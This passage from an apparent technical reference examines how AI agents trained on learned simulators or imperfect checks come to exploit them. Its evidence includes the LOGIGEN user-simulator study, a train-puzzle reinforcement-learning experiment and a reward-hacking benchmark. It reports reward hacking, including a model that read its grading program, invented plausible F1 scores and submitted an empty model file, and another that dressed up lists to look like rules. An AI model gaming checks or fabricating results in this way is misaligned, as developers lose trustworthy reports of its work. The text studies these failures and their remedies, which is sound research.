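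A wrongly ordered pair matters little if the two policies are almost equally good, so the researchers also ask when a simulator can be wrong about a pair by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Their answer depends on how far ahead the agent plans and on $\delta$, the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for any single step.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step on which its project's files are intact, and at every step it saves its work with tool A or tool B. In reality, A is safe and each use of B has a 1% chance of permanently destroying the project. The simulator swaps the two tools, so $\delta$ is 0.01. One policy always uses A and another always uses B. An agent trained in the simulator learns to use B.

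The *effective horizon* $h$ is roughly the number of steps that count towards the total. Always using A earns $h$ in reality, and always using B earns $h/(1+(h-1)\delta)$.

| Effective horizon | Real reward with A | Real reward with B | Loss from choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 11 steps | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 101 steps | 101 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

The simulator's error is the same in every row, but over 101 steps it costs the agent half of its reward. The *safe horizon* is the longest horizon at which no pair can be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions, for rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

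$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 11 steps, matching the table. A simpler, more cautious rule is to stay below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which gives 10. The simulator's error would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.0001, to extend the safe horizon from 11 steps to 101.

The theorem proves that a wrongly ordered pair exists, but not that training will find it, that the difference will be large, or that an agent trained in the simulator will end up worse than it began. DSWorld ranked pairs of programs no better than chance, yet its agent improved in live tests. In robotics, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compared policies trained in seven learned environments. All the policies beat the one they started from, but they did worse than policies trained in the original simulator.

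The theorem's assumptions also fit language-model agents poorly. The proof assumes a finite environment whose full state the agent can see, and an agent whose action probabilities can vary freely in each state. A neural network has far fewer weights than there are possible histories, so it can't adjust its behaviour separately for each one. The theorem may not strictly apply to such a network, but the network could still learn to exploit the substitute.

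The safe horizon is just as hard to use, because $\delta$ is the largest error anywhere. If a simulator confidently predicts a clean run for even one program that always crashes, $\delta$ is close to 1, and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ is only about two steps. The analysis also assumes that the reward rule is known and correct. When a model predicts the score, an agent that makes a single proposal can exploit the prediction without planning ahead.

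### A simulator with too little variety

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Baidu tested how a simulator's variety affects what an agent learns. They trained customer-service agents to talk to a user and change records in a database. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the user, but the database was real, and the reward depended on how closely its final contents matched the correct ones. An agent could therefore exploit the simulator only through the conversation, for example by finding a phrasing that made the simulated user give away extra information.

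Zeng and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model in two versions of this environment. In one, the simulated user had a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses words, so this user replied to similar questions in much the same way each time. In the other, the temperature was 1.0 and the replies varied more.

During training, the agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards and improved faster than the agent with the varied user. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 playing the user. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with the predictable user peaked after 600 to 700 updates and then fell sharply. Its score didn't fall with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, so testing only with the familiar simulator would not have revealed the decline. The score of the agent trained with the varied user held steady or improved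 with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent's.

This is good evidence that an agent can earn high simulated reward while getting worse at working with a different user. Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to exploitation, but an agent that had only become used to a narrow range of replies would produce the same curves. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user rather than a human customer, and the comparison appears to rest on one training run per temperature.

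Variety of this kind would help less with predicted experiment scores. Raising a simulator's temperature spreads out its predictions, but if it consistently overestimates the scores of large networks, the average prediction for them will still be too high, and training responds to that average.

### Reinforcement learning and imperfect checks

Agents exploit imperfect checks even when no simulator is involved. Helff and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that reinforcement learning can cause this. They trained two copies of an open 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B, on their train puzzles, changing only the reward. One copy was rewarded for getting the labels right on the original puzzle, and the other for giving an answer that worked after the trains were renamed.

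For about 250 updates, the copy with the weaker check did equally well under both checks. Its reward then kept rising while its score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. After 500 updates, the difference had reached about 3.5 points, out of a maximum reward of 10, but it stayed near zero for the copy trained with renaming. Each copy was trained only once, because a run took about 48 hours on 64 H100 GPUs. Still, the result shows that an agent can train honestly for hundreds of updates before it discovers a shortcut, and DSWorld's ten updates would have been far too few to reveal one like this.

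Results from released models were consistent with the experiment. Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters used no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, whereas Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, used 13. Across all the models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list of trains to look like a rule, so judging an agent by whether its explanation looks right is unreliable.

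In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) examined 13 models on longer tasks in which they executed real code. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of its evaluations and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both started from the same pretrained model, but R1-Zero's further training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitation. Each model had about 275 evaluations, so V3 took a shortcut in one or two and R1-Zero in about 38, a difference too large to be due to chance. But all of the training after the shared starting point differed, so this comparison, unlike the experiment by Helff and colleagues, can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

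R1-Zero took one of its shortcuts on a task that required it to prepare data, train a model and report the model's precision, recall and F1 score, three measures of classification performance. R1-Zero read the checking program and found that it never loaded the trained model. It then invented plausible scores and submitted them with an empty model file. The visible check accepted the submission, and only a hidden recalculation of the scores exposed the fabrication.

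A live run therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate score. If the reward comes from a number that the program prints, an agent can print a false one in either a live run or a simulator. Substitutes do prevent some cheating, since an agent that only picks entries from a table can't edit the grading program. Thaman found that safeguards can also prevent much of the cheating in live environments. Restricting access to files, checking each step and protecting the grading program cut the average shortcut rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

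### Direct tests on research agents

The clearest evidence of steering by a machine-learning research agent comes from Lin and colleagues. When their predictor received no new live results, it eventually ranked the agent's proposals worse than chance. However, their agent never had to read a simulated result and respond to it.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues came closest to testing whether agents that write and revise programs learn to exploit predicted rewards. They compared training on predicted rewards with training on live ones, and the agent trained on predictions alone improved less. Either exploitation or noise in the rewards could have caused the smaller improvement. Tracking one agent's predicted and live scores through a long training run would help separate these two causes.

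Nobody appears to have applied the relabelling or shuffling test to an agent trained on a table or simulator of machine-learning experiments. Guo and colleagues found that misleading training examples raised their agent's regret, which suggests some memorisation. Huai and colleagues showed that hiding results lowers agents' scores, but they tested existing language models rather than training any on a substitute.

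### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Live checks during training have the best support. They revealed that the game-playing agent had collapsed while the learned model showed progress, and Lin and colleagues used them to keep their predictor useful. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends comparing successive versions of an agent, because a reliable simulator should rank them in the same order as live tests do. It calls training an agent against the simulator the strictest test, because the agent will find errors that recorded examples don't reveal.

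Such checks are practical if they are infrequent. Testing five versions of an agent on 20 tasks, with three attempts per task and ten one-hour experiments per attempt, would take 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with 5,120 for a single update with live runs in the hypothetical example at the start of this reference. The tasks have to be separate from those used to correct the predictor, or the predictor may become accurate only on the tasks that developers check.

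Retraining the simulator on the agent's own live results addresses the cause of the problem. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulators that predict text, describes how their answers drift from reality as an agent reaches situations missing from the training data. The experiment by Lin and colleagues directly supports retraining. In robotics, *WoVR* (2026) also keeps its simulator aligned with the changing agent and reports improvements on real robots, but it combines this with other measures, so the benefit of each is unclear.

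Using several simulators helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose four simulators each have an error with a standard deviation of 1, and any two of their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging their predictions lowers the standard deviation of the error to 0.79. In the example with 16 candidates, the overestimate of the chosen candidate falls from 1.25 to 0.87, and its true gain rises from 1.25 to 1.39. If the errors were independent, the overestimate would fall to 0.40. Language models that learned from similar text probably share many errors, so the overestimate is likely to be closer to 0.87 than to 0.40.

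Simulating only a few steps at a time limits how far errors can build up. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) proposed this for agents that learn to control simulated bodies. Its method starts from a state that the agent reached in the real environment, simulates a few steps, and then returns to another real state. The safe-horizon formula also supports keeping simulations short. A research agent could start from a recorded workspace, see two or three predicted outputs, and then have its final program run live. The last run should be live because shortening the simulation does not prevent an overrated final score. MLE-World matched 77.9% of real outputs, so if its errors were independent, three predictions in a row would all be right 47% of the time, and ten in a row 8% of the time. No published experiment seems to have varied the number of simulated steps for machine-learning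 research agents.

A penalty for uncertainty lowers the reward when the predictor is unsure. Suppose again that true gains have a standard deviation of 1. Program A has a predicted gain of 2.5 and an expected prediction error of 2, while program B has a predicted gain of 2.0 and an expected error of 0.5. By the formula used for the 16 candidates, A's true gain is 2.5/(1 + 4) = 0.5 on average and B's is 2.0/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. A sensible penalty would therefore favour B, even though A has the higher raw prediction. If every prediction had the same uncertainty, the penalty would lower all the scores equally and not change the choice.

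Penalties of this kind have some support outside machine-learning research. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites MOReL, which treats highly uncertain steps as dead ends and has a guarantee on the resulting agent's performance. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a robot policy on simulated sequences, scoring how unrealistic each one looks and reducing the influence of false ones. A confidence gate like MLE-World's instead triggers a live run when the predictor is uncertain. All of these methods depend on the predictor being uncertain where it is wrong, so none corrects a confident overestimate.

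Whether uncertainty should lower or raise a program's score depends on how the score is used. MLE-World's UCB search gives a program a bonus when its predicted result is uncertain, because a live run may follow and correct the prediction. If the prediction itself is the reward, the same bonus would train the agent to write programs whose results the simulator can't predict reliably.

Adding noise to a lookup table is the least well-supported way to discourage memorisation. NAS-Bench-101 already returns one of three stored runs at random, but none of the studies described here tests whether this helps. It probably does not, because random noise leaves each entry's average unchanged, so an agent can still learn over many rollouts which entry earns the highest average reward. Developers could instead change the table between rollouts, for example by rescaling the learning rates as in the relabelling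 test. The best entry would then move, and the agent would have to read the results to find it.
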